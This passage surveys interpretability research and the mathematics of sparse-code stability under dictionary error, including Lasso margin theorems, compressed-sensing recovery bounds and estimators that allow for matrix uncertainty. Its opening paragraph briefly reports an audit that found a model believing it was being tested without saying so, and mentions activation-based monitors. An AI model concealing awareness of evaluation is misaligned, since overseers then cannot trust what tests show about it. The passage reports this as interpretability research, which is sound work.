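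SAEs are still in use, but they are now one tool among several. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them valuable and presents a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the output of an SAE still takes work to interpret. A natural language autoencoder uses one language model to turn an activation vector into a written description and another to turn the description back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. As with SAEs, training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful explanations, so the team checked its findings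 with independent methods. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Researchers at Goodfire have questioned whether neurons were ever as hard to interpret as they seemed. Cammarata, who helped find the original example of superposition in an image model, now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. He attributes the confusing neurons in that model's last layer mainly to its architecture. With ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data, he finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he preliminarily estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function when strongly active in a given direction, positive or negative.

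The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a newer Qwen model on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since similar passages that don't activate the neuron would be harder to rule out. Tigges and colleagues also state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

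If these findings hold up, they weaken the case for training SAEs on neurons, where Bricken and colleagues started. They are less relevant to the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to, where Heap and colleagues and many others train their SAEs. Neurons have a natural set of axes because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. It applies no such function to the individual entries of the residual stream. One could rotate the residual stream, adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and leave the model's behaviour essentially unchanged. There is therefore no special reason to treat its individual entries as features, and some other criterion is needed to pick out the directions.

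## How much a sparse code moves when the dictionary changes slightly

Training finds the feature directions only approximately, whatever criterion defines them. An approximate dictionary would be good enough if small errors in the atoms caused only small errors in the codes. With the Lasso encoder, how much the code changes depends on the atoms and the input. The change in the code can be smaller than the change in the dictionary or more than sixty times as large.

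### Two examples with the same dictionary error

Both examples use two atoms in the plane and λ = 0.1. In each, the dictionary changes from D to D̃, with a dictionary error ε of 0.01. This error is the operator norm of D̃ − D, which is the largest length of (D̃ − D)z when z has length 1.

The first example uses the orthonormal atoms d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1) and the input x = (0.9, 0.3). Soft thresholding at 0.1 gives the code (0.8, 0.2). If we rotate both atoms by 0.01 radians (about 0.57°), their correlations with x become 0.903 and 0.291, and the code becomes (0.803, 0.191). The code moves by about 0.0095, slightly less than the 0.01 that each atom moves.

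Now let x = (1, 0), with atoms d₁ and d₂ each 0.01 radians from x, on opposite sides. By symmetry, the code uses them equally and is about (0.45, 0.45). If d₁ rotates by 0.01 radians to lie exactly on x while d₂ stays fixed, d₁ alone can represent the input, and the code becomes (0.9, 0).

| | Orthonormal atoms | Nearly parallel atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Code before | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.45, 0.45) |
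| Code after | (0.803, 0.191) | (0.9, 0) |
| Movement of the code | 0.0095 | 0.64 |
| Movement of the reconstruction | 0.0014 | 0.000005 |

The reconstruction changes less in the second example than in the first, so checking reconstruction quality would not reveal the problem. Someone reading the codes as features would report two equally strong features before the dictionary change and one feature twice as strong after it.

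Because the two atoms are nearly parallel, any split of 0.9 between them gives nearly the same reconstruction and exactly the same L1 norm. The objective therefore barely changes when one coefficient falls and the other rises by the same amount, so tiny differences in angle decide the split. As d₁ moves toward x, the code changes continuously but very steeply. When d₁ is halfway to x, the code is about (0.62, 0.28), and d₂ drops out once d₁ is within about 0.0005 radians of x.

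### The encoder margin

One source of instability is near-redundancy among the atoms in use, which the s-incoherence μ_s measures. For the orthonormal pair, μ₂ is 1. For the nearly parallel pair, it falls from 0.0002 to 0.00005 when the dictionary changes.

A slight change in the dictionary can also bring an unused atom into the code, if the absolute value of the atom's correlation with the residual r is just below λ. The code need not move far when this happens, because the new coefficient starts from zero. But if the new atom is nearly a linear combination of other active atoms, the code can then move a long way by shifting weight between it and them. To predict how far a code can move, we therefore need to know which atoms might become active.

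Mehta and Gray handle this with the s-margin, the encoder margin for a chosen number s. Each atom has a gap λ − |dⱼᵀr|, which is zero for active atoms. The s-margin is the (s + 1)-th smallest gap. If it is at least τ, all but s atoms are at least τ away from entering the code.

The number s can exceed the number of active atoms. This helps when one or two unused atoms are almost tied with the active ones, because we can count them among the s and consider only the gaps of the remaining atoms. However, a larger s gives a smaller μ_s, since a larger group of atoms is more likely to be nearly redundant.

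The three-atom dictionary from earlier, with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), shows the trade-off. With the input scaled down to x = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and λ = 0.25, the code is (0, 0, 0.75), the residual is (0.15, 0.2), and the gaps of the three atoms are 0.1, 0.05 and 0. Increasing s from 1 to 2 doubles the margin from 0.05 to 0.1 but reduces μₛ from 1 to 0.2.

### The Sparse Coding Stability Theorem

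Mehta and Gray wanted to know how well a predictor trained on sparse codes performs on new data. Their approach required nearby dictionaries to produce nearby codes, so they first proved a theorem about this. They presented it at ICML in *Sparsity-Based Generalization Bounds for Predictive Sparse Coding* (2013).

Let the dictionary have p atoms, and let z and z̃ be the Lasso codes of the same input x under D and D̃. The theorem assumes that:

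- x and all atoms of both dictionaries have length at most 1;
- μ_s(D) and μ_s(D̃) are both at least μ, for some μ > 0;
- at least p − s atoms have |dᵢᵀr| < λ − τ, where r is the residual under D and τ > 0;
- the dictionary error is at most ε, and ε ≤ τ²λ/43.

Then

‖z̃ − z‖ ≤ 3ε√s/(λμ)

and the p − s atoms with the margin stay inactive in the new code. The largest error that the last condition allows, τ²λ/43, is the permissible radius. For larger errors the theorem gives no guarantee. For smaller ones it also limits how much margin the code loses. An error of a quarter of the permissible radius uses up at most half the margin, so the new code has at least τ/2 left.

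In the three-atom example with s = 1, the permissible radius is about 0.000015 and the code moves by at most 12ε. With s = 2, the radius is four times as large, but the bound rises to about 85ε.

We can also apply the theorem to the two opening examples. With two atoms and s = 2, there are no other atoms to check, so only the incoherence matters. For the orthonormal pair, the bound is 0.42, about 45 times the actual movement. For the nearly parallel pair, it is about 8,500. This bound is uninformative, because a Lasso code for an input of length 1 has length at most 1/(2λ) = 5, so two such codes are at most 10 apart. Choosing s = 1 does not help, because if we start from the dictionary with d₁ on x, the unused atom has a gap of only 0.000005, and the permissible radius is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

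The published statements differ in some details. Mehta and Gray's main text defines the encoder without the factor ½ on the squared error, but their proof includes it. The margin only makes sense with the ½, because without it an active atom would have a correlation of λ/2 and would seem far from entering the code. The paper also defines μ_s as the squared singular value, but one line in the proof's assumptions omits the square. The last step of the proof needs the square, and Mehta's 2013 thesis, *On Sparse Representations and New Meta-Learning Paradigms for Representation Learning*, includes it in the definition. The thesis also has a related constant of 243 where the paper has 387, which suggests a permissible radius of τ²λ/27, about 1.6 times the paper's.

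### Why the theorem holds

Most of the proof shows that the unused atoms stay unused. Both codes then use the same s atoms, and the remaining problem is small and well-behaved.

Mehta and Gray first bound the difference between the optimal values of the two Lasso problems. The all-zero code has an objective value of ½‖x‖², which is at most ½, so the optimal code z also has an objective value of at most ½. Hence λ‖z‖₁ ≤ ½, and z has length at most 1/(2λ). Using z with the new dictionary moves the reconstruction by at most ε/(2λ). This raises the objective at most slightly, and the new optimal value is no higher than the objective at z. The same argument works with the dictionaries swapped, so the two optimal values differ by at most ε/λ.

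Next come the lengths of the reconstructions. If we multiply the optimality condition dⱼᵀr = λ·sign(zⱼ) by zⱼ and add up over the active atoms, we get rᵀDz = λ‖z‖₁. Substituting this into the objective shows that the optimal value is

½(‖x‖² − ‖Dz‖²)

Since the optimal values are close, the squared lengths of Dz and D̃z̃ must be close too, and they differ by at most 2ε/λ.

Two vectors of similar length can still point in different directions, so the proof needs another step to show that the reconstructions are close. Consider the code halfway between z and z̃. Its L1 norm is at most the average of the two L1 norms. Its squared-error term is lower than the average of the other two by ⅛‖Dz − Dz̃‖². If both codes are nearly optimal for D and their reconstructions are far apart, the halfway code would beat the optimum, which is impossible. Working through the constants, Mehta and Gray obtain

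‖Dz − Dz̃‖² ≤ 26ε/λ

The permissible radius is small because of the square on the left side. Because of this square, the theorem can only bound the distance between the reconstructions by a multiple of √ε, which is much larger than ε when ε is small.

An unused atom's correlation with the residual can change for three reasons: the atom itself moves, the changed dictionary acts on the new code, and the reconstruction moves. The first two effects together contribute at most ε(1 + 1/λ), and the third at most √(26ε/λ). For the largest permitted dictionary change, these bounds are less than 0.05τ and about 0.78τ, respectively. Their sum is below the margin τ, so the atom's correlation stays below λ and the atom stays out of the code.

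Both codes now lie within the same s atoms. Mehta and Gray rewrite the Lasso as a quadratic program and compare the optimality conditions of the two problems. Write Δ = z̃ − z and E = D̃ − D. In the ½ form the comparison gives

‖D̃Δ‖² ≤ (EΔ)ᵀr − (D̃Δ)ᵀEz

Because Δ uses at most s atoms, the left side is at least μ‖Δ‖². On the right, r has length at most 1, z has length at most 1/(2λ), and s atoms of length 1 can stretch Δ by at most √s. The right side is therefore at most ε‖Δ‖(1 + √s/(2λ)). Dividing by μ‖Δ‖ gives

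‖Δ‖ ≤ (ε/μ)(1 + √s/(2λ))

For λ below 1, this is at most 3ε√s/(2λμ), half of Mehta and Gray's bound. The *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, which uses the ½ form throughout, also has the constant 3/2.

The bound is loose mostly because it assumes the worst about r and z. If we keep their actual lengths, and use ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖D̃Δ‖/√μ in place of the factor √s, the same inequality gives

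‖Δ‖ ≤ ε(‖r‖/μ + ‖z‖/√μ)

In the orthonormal example, r has length 0.14 and z has length 0.82, so this bound is 0.0097, close to the actual movement of 0.0095. The theorem allows for a residual of length 1 and a code of length 5.

### A guarantee that the support stays the same

The theorem does not determine which of the s atoms each code uses. Any of these atoms can enter or leave the support when the dictionary changes, as d₂ did in the second example. This matters a great deal for interpretation because the support is the list of features that a reader sees.

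Mehta and Gray's second theorem guarantees an unchanged support under stronger conditions. The code may have at most s active atoms, and every active coefficient must exceed τ in absolute value. Every unused atom must have a gap above τ, so there is no longer any freedom to set aside a few near-ties. The permissible radius becomes

τμ/((s + μ)/λ + √s + μ)

Within this radius the two codes have the same support, and the code moves by at most (ε/μ)(√s/λ + 1).

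The proof is more direct. If the support and signs stay the same, the optimality conditions for the active atoms become s linear equations with one solution. To confirm that this solution is the Lasso code, we check both the active and unused atoms. The coefficients have moved by less than τ, so none has reached zero or changed sign. The correlations of the unused atoms have also changed by less than τ, so they are still below λ. This proof involves no square root of ε, and the radius is proportional to τ, whereas in the first theorem it is proportional to τ².

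The difference is large when margins are small. With λ = 0.2, s = 10 and μ = 0.5, the two permissible radii are:

| Margin τ | First theorem | Second theorem | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000047 | 0.00089 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000116 | 0.00045 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 0.00000047 | 0.000089 | 191 |

The first theorem sometimes allows a larger error than the second. The second theorem's radius shrinks as s grows or μ falls, while the first radius does not involve s or μ. For example, when τ = 0.05, λ = 0.2, s = 100 and μ = 0.1, the first radius is slightly larger.

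The condition on the coefficients may also be hard to meet. A typical code has some weak coefficients, and a single one of size 0.001 forces τ below 0.001 even if every unused atom is far from entering the code. The first theorem has no such requirement, because its proof holds whether a weak atom stays in the code or drops out.

### How small the permissible radius is

The first theorem's radius has a ceiling that does not depend on the data. If λ is at least as large as every atom's correlation with x, the all-zero code meets the optimality conditions. With inputs and atoms of length at most 1, no correlation exceeds 1, so a non-zero code requires λ < 1. A gap λ − |dⱼᵀr| cannot exceed λ, so the margin τ must be below λ. Hence

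τ²λ/43 < λ³/43 < 1/43 ≈ 0.023

The middle expression is more informative, because nobody would use a λ close to 1. At λ = 0.2 the radius is below 0.00019 for every input and every dictionary, and at λ = 0.1 it is below 0.000024. For the margin condition to apply to the dictionary error of 0.01 in the opening examples, λ must be above 0.75. With a penalty that strong, even an atom identical to the input would get a coefficient below 0.25.

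The operator norm of the dictionary error is at least as large as the error in any single atom, so keeping it below 1/43 requires every atom to have a cosine above 0.9997 with its counterpart. At λ = 0.2, the cosine must be within 2 × 10⁻⁸ of 1.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for stability. The orthonormal example suggests this, and the three-atom example shows it more clearly. There, the permissible radius with s = 1 is about 0.000015. If we turn d₃ away from d₂ and keep the other atoms fixed, d₂ enters the code only after d₃ has turned by about 0.097 radians, more than 6,000 times that radius. Up to that point, the code moves by only 0.005.

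Mehta and Gray think their condition is much stronger than necessary. In the theorem, the required margin grows with √ε. For an error of 0.001 at λ = 0.2, the required margin is 0.46, which is impossible because the margin cannot exceed λ. They conjecture that a margin proportional to ε should be enough.

A continuity argument supports this, if we let the radius depend on μ as well. Move the dictionary from D to D̃ in a straight line. As long as the p − s atoms stay inactive, the inequality from the last step of the proof applies at each point along the way, and it limits the change in the residual to ε(1/√μ + 1/λ). An unused atom itself moves by at most ε. Its correlation with the residual therefore changes by at most

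ε(1 + 1/λ + 1/√μ)

If this is below τ, no unused atom can reach λ anywhere on the line, so all of them stay inactive up to D̃. The argument needs μ_s to be at least μ along the whole line, which is very nearly guaranteed by the condition at the two ends when ε is small compared with √μ. For λ = 0.2, τ = 0.05 and μ = 0.5, the allowed error is about 0.0067. This is nearly 600 times the radius of the first theorem and 15 times that of the second, and it requires no minimum size for the active coefficients. However, it is still small and shrinks to zero as τ does.

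How we measure the dictionary error also matters, because the operator norm can be much larger than the error in any one atom. Many small errors in the same direction add up, so with 16,384 atoms the norm can be up to 128 times the largest single-atom error. Kumagai (2016), in *Learning Bound for Parameter Transfer Learning*, proved a version of the theorem that uses the largest single-atom error instead, to support prediction bounds for dictionaries learned on one data set and used on another. For an input of length at most 1, the permissible radius is τ²λ/64, which has a slightly worse constant but no longer depends on the number of atoms. This works because the L1 norm of a Lasso code is at most ‖x‖²/(2λ), which limits how far the errors in different atoms can add up in one reconstruction.

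Kumagai's version also covers inputs with larger norms, with the radius divided by ‖x‖⁴. If we double x and λ together, the code and the margin also double and the relative movement of the code stays the same, so the smaller radius does not mean that scaling up the data makes codes less stable. But we do have to normalise the inputs before comparing values of λ or τ with the numbers above.

### Margins measured on images

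The theorem is only useful if real inputs have margins. Mehta and Gray measured them on two collections of handwritten digits, USPS and MNIST. They scaled each image to length 1 and trained dictionaries of 50, 100, 200 and 400 atoms, each with three values of λ, together with a classifier that separates the digit 4 from the other digits. For every s, they recorded the smallest s-margin over the whole training set, so a single image with a near-tie could lower the result.

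Mehta and Gray compared these margins with the largest number of active atoms in any training image's code. If s equals that number, the margin can be close to zero, because some image may have an unused atom that has almost entered its code. But the margin was clearly positive once s was a few atoms larger, and they suggest that doubling s may be enough for a moderate margin.

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, repeated the measurement under the name "encoder gap". Using learned dictionaries and held-out validation images, they found positive gaps on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The gap grew with both s and λ, but a larger s makes near-redundancy more likely and a larger λ worsens the fit.

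A positive margin can still guarantee little stability, because the radius depends on the margin's square. If every image had a margin of 0.05, a quarter of the largest possible value at λ = 0.2, the first theorem would still cover only dictionary errors up to about 0.00001. The measurements also come from images, and Mehta and Gray's experiments used at most 400 atoms. A dictionary with tens of thousands of atoms has many more inactive atoms that could nearly tie with the active ones.

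Sulam and colleagues show that when the data are sparse combinations of atoms plus noise, the gap is positive for s above the true number of active atoms, provided that this number is below ⅓(1 + 1/coherence) and λ is suitably matched to the noise. They also created artificial signals with 15 active atoms out of 120 in 100 dimensions, and computed their gaps for several values of λ. These signals don't meet the condition, because any 120 atoms in 100 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.041, which limits the number of active atoms to eight.

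Under Kumagai's assumptions for sparse data, the margin is at least tλ with high probability, for a chosen t between 0 and 1. The probability of failure becomes negligible in high dimensions if λ shrinks like d^(−1/4), where d is the dimension of the data, but the more usual choice of d^(−1/2) gives no useful guarantee. For d = 512 and t = ½, setting λ = d^(−1/4) ≈ 0.21 gives a permissible radius of about 0.00004 per atom. The coherence condition is also strict, allowing at most two active atoms at a time for a dictionary of 1,024 atoms in 512 dimensions.

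### Changing the input and the dictionary together

In practice, the input may also be slightly wrong. Sulam and colleagues studied adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. They wanted a stability theorem that still holds after someone adds a vector v of length at most ν to the input x.

Their condition on the gap, measured on the unaltered input, is

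τ > 2ν + √ε·[5(1 + ν)/√λ + 2 + (1 + ν)/λ]

If it holds, and ε ≤ 2λ/(1 + ν)², the codes of the altered input under D and D̃ differ by at most

3(1 + ν)²ε√s/(2λ(1 − η_s))

Here η_s is the restricted isometry constant of order s, so 1 − η_s plays the role of μ. The proof follows Mehta and Gray's steps with slightly larger constants.

The new term, 2ν, limits how much the attacker can shrink the gap when the dictionary has no error. Sulam and colleagues prove that, for a fixed dictionary, changing the input by at most ν changes the reconstruction by at most ν. The residual is the input minus the reconstruction, so it changes by at most 2ν, and so does its correlation with any atom. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an input whose gap is below 2ν, even if the dictionary is perfect.

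For example, suppose λ = 0.2 and τ = 0.15. If the input does not change, the condition allows a dictionary error of up to 0.000068. If the input may change by as little as 0.05, that change uses up two thirds of the gap, and the permissible error falls by a factor of about ten, to about 0.000007.

The factor of 2 is conservative. For a fixed dictionary, the Lasso residual is the projection of x onto the convex set of vectors whose correlation with every atom is at most λ in absolute value. Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart, so the residual moves by at most ν, and a gap above ν is enough when only the input changes.

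The formula compares two codes of the same altered input. To compare the code of the original input under D with the code of the altered input under D̃, we have to add the movement caused by the change in the input. If both codes use only the same s atoms, this movement is at most ν/√μ, because the reconstruction moves by at most ν and the distance between reconstructions is at least √μ times the distance between codes. With ν = 0.05 and μ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.07. For errors within the permissible radius, this is usually much more than the dictionary contributes.

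Sulam and colleagues use the same fact to certify classifications. For a two-class linear classifier on the codes, the label cannot change if ν is below both half the gap and √(1 − η_s) times the classifier's margin. This requires no assumptions about how the data arose, because one can compute the gap for each input. One has to replace η_s with a bound based on pairwise correlations between atoms.

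### Adding a squared penalty

All these guarantees fail when active atoms are nearly parallel, because μ is then close to zero. Mehta and Gray point out that adding a small squared penalty to the L1 penalty avoids this. The combination, which statisticians call the elastic net, minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + ½λ₂‖z‖²

The extra term makes the objective curve in every direction, including those where near-redundant atoms would otherwise leave it flat. λ₂ then replaces μ in the stability bound, and the guarantee holds without a margin or any assumption about the dictionary.

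In the second opening example, setting λ₂ = 0.01 reduces the code's movement from 0.64 to 0.0035. The code is about (0.448, 0.448) before d₁ turns onto x and (0.450, 0.445) afterwards. But the new code is less sparse. It splits x almost equally between two atoms even though d₁ now matches x exactly, whereas the plain Lasso uses d₁ alone.

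## Recovering a true sparse code with an inaccurate dictionary

Mehta and Gray's theorems compare two Lasso codes of the same input. The two codes can be close to each other but far from the features that produced the input. A second family of guarantees, from signal processing, assumes that the input is x = Dz* for some true sparse code z*, and bounds the distance between z* and the code computed with a slightly wrong dictionary D̃. Under this assumption, much larger dictionary errors are tolerable.

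### Dictionary error as noise

Adding and subtracting D̃z* gives

x = D̃z* + (D − D̃)z*

To someone who has only D̃, the second term looks like noise added to a signal that is exactly sparse in D̃. Its length is at most ε‖z*‖. Only the active atoms contribute to it, so if z* has k non-zero entries and each atom's error is at most a, its length is also at most a√k‖z*‖. This second bound does not depend on the number of atoms in the dictionary.

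We can therefore borrow results about noisy data from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The standard method there is basis pursuit, which finds the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reconstruct the input well enough:

minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to ‖x − D̃z‖ ≤ η

where η is an allowance for noise. Let δ be the restricted isometry constant of D̃ for sets of 2k atoms. Candès (2008), in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing*, proved that if δ is below √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 and the noise is no larger than η, the solution ẑ satisfies

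‖ẑ − z*‖ ≤ Cη, with C = 4√(1 + δ)/(1 − (1 + √2)δ)

The constant is 4 for a perfectly conditioned dictionary and about 8.5 at δ = 0.2. It rises to 16.5 at δ = 0.3 and 138 at δ = 0.4.

Suppose δ = 0.2, ε = 0.01 and ‖z*‖ = 1. The noise is at most 0.01, so the code error is at most about 0.085. If every non-zero coefficient of z* is larger than 0.17, we can recover the correct support by discarding estimated coefficients of 0.085 or less. Ten equally strong features meet this condition because each has a coefficient of about 0.32. For comparison, the margin-based theorem of Mehta and Gray gives no guarantee for ε = 0.01 unless λ is above 0.75.

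The bound is also fairly tight in easy cases. In the earlier example, where two orthonormal atoms both rotate by 0.01 radians, the bound for a true code of (0.9, 0.3) is 0.038, and the actual error of basis pursuit is 0.016.

However, η has to be at least as large as the noise, so we need to know roughly how wrong the dictionary is and how large z* is. Any part of the input that is not a sparse combination of atoms also counts as noise. If this part makes up 10% of an activation's squared length, the noise is about 0.32 for an input of length 1. At δ = 0.2 the bound is then 2.7, more than twice the length of the code. Candès's theorem does allow z* to have small coefficients beyond the k largest, but this adds a term to the bound proportional to the L1 norm of those small coefficients divided by √k.

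The Lasso encoder needs a further correction because it shrinks coefficients. Even with orthonormal atoms and no dictionary error, a Lasso code with k active atoms is λ√k away from z*, which is 0.63 for λ = 0.2 and k = 10. This shrinkage did not matter when we compared two Lasso codes, since both shrink in much the same way. Basis pursuit shrinks coefficients only until the residual reaches η, so its bias falls as the dictionary improves.

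### Why the bound needs no margin

Write h = ẑ − z* for the error, and S for the support of z*. The true code satisfies the constraint, so ẑ, which has the smallest L1 norm of all codes that do, cannot have a larger one than z*. Outside S, every bit of h adds to the L1 norm, and inside S, h can reduce the norm by at most its own size. Hence

‖h outside S‖₁ ≤ ‖h on S‖₁

Both codes also reconstruct x to within η, so ‖D̃h‖ ≤ 2η. The first inequality means h is concentrated on a few atoms. The RIP then prevents D̃ from shrinking h much, so h must be small.

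This argument holds whichever atoms ẑ uses. An unused atom that is almost tied with the active ones may well enter the code, but only with a small coefficient. Mehta and Gray need a margin because they must keep the unused atoms out before they can compare the codes. Candès instead makes stronger assumptions about the dictionary and the data, requiring every set of 2k atoms to be close to orthogonal and the input to be really sparse.

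If the dictionary is exact and there is no noise, weaker assumptions are enough. All codes with k atoms are distinguishable only if the spark, the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms, exceeds 2k. Basis pursuit finds these codes if the dictionary D has the null space property, meaning that every non-zero h with Dh = 0 has a smaller L1 norm on any k atoms than on the rest. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives this property from the RIP with a constant below 1/3. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) extends both conditions to a learned matrix, but only if that matrix has exactly the same null space as the true one. A dictionary with small errors generally has a different null space. Neither condition gives the rate at which the code error grows with the dictionary error, so we need a quantitative condition such as the RIP.

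Something like a margin returns if we want the Lasso encoder to leave out every false atom. Fit each atom outside S by least squares on the atoms in S, add up the absolute coefficients, and let θ be the largest of these sums. Without dictionary error, the Lasso residual depends only on the atoms in S, and its correlation with any other atom is at most θλ. Noise can add at most ε‖z*‖. No false atom can therefore enter if

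ε‖z*‖ < λ(1 − θ)

The right side is a guaranteed encoder margin for inputs with this support. If D̃ is the three-atom dictionary, λ = 0.25, and the input is a single feature of strength 1 whose true direction is close to d₃, then θ = 0.8 and the condition allows ε up to 0.05. Mehta and Gray's permissible radius for the same margin is about 0.000015. Candès's theorem does not apply because two atoms with a cosine of 0.8 already have δ = 0.8.

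The requirement on θ is hard to avoid. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague, 2026) reviews the closely related irrepresentable condition, which is sufficient and essentially necessary for the Lasso to select only correct variables. It also stresses that a method can estimate the coefficients accurately without selecting the right variables, and vice versa.

### Restricted isometry after a change in the dictionary

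Candès's bound requires the RIP for D̃, the dictionary we have. A theorist who is willing to assume it for the true dictionary D has to show that it survives the error. Herman and Strohmer (2009) did this in *General Deviants*. They measure the error relative to the dictionary: the most that D̃ − D can stretch a code with 2k atoms, divided by the most that D can stretch one. If this ratio is at most ρ, and D has constant δ, then D̃ has a constant of at most

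(1 + δ)(1 + ρ)² − 1

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which bounds how much D̃ can stretch a sparse code by the sum of how much D and the error can each stretch it. Herman and Strohmer give two examples of how the error affects the recovery constant C.

| δ of the true dictionary | Relative error ρ | δ of the inaccurate dictionary, at most | C without error | C with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
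| 0.1 | 5% | 0.213 | 5.53 | 9.06 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.224 | 8.47 | 9.64 |

Dictionary error therefore harms recovery by adding noise and by increasing the factor that multiplies it. For small errors, the added noise has the larger effect. The guarantee no longer holds once the new constant could reach 0.414, which happens at a relative error of about 8.6% when δ = 0.2. Even for a perfectly conditioned dictionary, the guarantee requires a relative error below 19%.

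The worst case occurs when D̃ is D multiplied by a number slightly above 1. Rotating all the atoms together changes the codes but not the restricted isometry constant.

Herman and Strohmer also ran simulations with random dictionaries of 512 atoms in 128 dimensions. They added random errors of 1%, 5% and 10% to the dictionaries and averaged the results over 100 trials. With ten active atoms, the relative code errors were 0.97%, 4.9% and 9.7%, close to the dictionary errors. The code error stayed roughly proportional to the dictionary error up to about 30 active atoms.

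These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem does not cover them, because a typical set of 20 random columns in 128 dimensions has a restricted isometry constant of around 0.9. However, the simulations were favourable because they used random errors, which partly cancel across atoms in a reconstruction. Errors that all point the same way would add up.

### When the signal falls between two atoms

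All of this assumes that each true feature has a close counterpart in D̃. *Sensitivity to Basis Mismatch in Compressed Sensing* (Chi, Scharf and colleagues, 2011) examines what happens when that assumption fails. In radar, sonar and spectral analysis, engineers often use a dictionary of sinusoids at evenly spaced frequencies, but a real source's frequency can fall between two of them.

Consider a signal of norm 1 whose frequency lies exactly halfway between two sinusoids in a grid of 512 orthonormal ones. In the true dictionary, this signal has one non-zero coefficient. On the grid, the two nearest atoms get coefficients of size 0.64, the next two 0.21, and the next two 0.13, with the sizes falling only in inverse proportion to the distance from the signal's frequency. The ten largest coefficients leave a reconstruction error of norm 0.20, and getting the error below 0.05 takes about 150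 atoms. Someone reading the code would therefore see many features where there is only one.

The grid dictionary has zero coherence and a restricted isometry constant of zero, the best possible values. Both quantities measure how the assumed atoms relate to one another, not whether the data are sparse in those atoms. The dictionary error, the distance from the true atom to the nearest grid atom, is 0.85, which is too large to treat as small noise. Even a source only a tenth of a grid step from an atom produces an error of 0.18.

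A finer grid reduces the distance from each signal to its nearest atom but makes neighbouring atoms more alike. Halving the spacing gives neighbouring atoms a cosine similarity of 0.64, which violates Candès's condition even for k = 1. The same trade-off could arise in an overcomplete dictionary for a network if a feature varies continuously, as the angle of an edge does, and the atoms represent only a few of its values.

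One remedy is to adjust the atoms while computing the sparse code. *Perturbed Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Teke, Gurbuz and Arikan, 2013) describes an algorithm that picks atoms one at a time and adjusts the chosen ones to fit the signal better. This works when we know how atoms can vary, for example by a shift in frequency, but we usually don't know this for an SAE.

### Estimators that allow for an inaccurate dictionary

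Statisticians have the same problem when they regress an outcome on variables measured with error. The matrix of measurements corresponds to the dictionary, and the regression coefficients correspond to the code. Rosenbaum and Tsybakov (2008), in *Sparse recovery under matrix uncertainty*, found that ignoring the error often gives decent predictions but makes the selected support very unstable.

Their alternative is the matrix uncertainty selector, or MU-selector. Suppose that no entry of D̃ is off by more than a. Then no entry of (D̃ − D)z* can exceed a‖z*‖₁, and the simplest version of the method is

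minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to |x − D̃z| ≤ a‖z‖₁ in every entry

The allowance grows with the candidate code, so the user does not need to know the size of z*. The true code always meets the constraint, whereas a Lasso tuned to the noise in x alone may exclude it. Rosenbaum and Tsybakov prove that the code error is at most proportional to the matrix error times ‖z*‖₁, provided that D does not overly shrink vectors concentrated on a few atoms. This condition is weaker than the RIP.

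They also describe a relative of the Lasso, which adds a multiple of ‖z‖₁² to the usual penalty. In the notation used here, its objective is

½‖x − D̃z‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + ½γ‖z‖₁²

The optimality conditions are those of the Lasso with λ replaced by λ + γ‖z‖₁. The threshold for using an atom therefore rises with the total strength of the code, ‖z‖₁. This makes sense because the dictionary error produces more noise when the code is stronger.

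In one experiment, Rosenbaum and Tsybakov generated random matrices with 100 rows and 500 columns, and capped every entry at 0.9 in absolute value before giving the matrix to the estimators. They chose between one and ten columns as the true support and ran 100 simulations for each support size. The table shows results for the MU-selector with an error allowance of 0.1. The thresholded Lasso drops coefficients below a cutoff based on the true coefficient size.

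| True support size | Atoms kept by Lasso | Atoms kept by MU-selector | Exact support, Lasso | Exact support, thresholded Lasso | Exact support, MU-selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 96.9 | 3.0 | 0 | 25 | 98 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 5.1 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| 10 | 98.0 | 10.3 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The Lasso always selected the true atoms, but it also selected about 90 false ones. Some of these result from Rosenbaum and Tsybakov's rule for setting λ, which is designed for good prediction and so favours extra atoms that compensate for the mismatch. The matrix error was also large, since a capped column has a cosine of only about 0.94 with the original.

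The MU-selector found an average of 7.9 of the ten true atoms. Reducing its allowance to 0.01 recovered all ten and cut the squared code error from 1.39 to 0.31, but the code then had 31.6 active atoms. A user therefore has to choose between more accurate coefficients and fewer false atoms.

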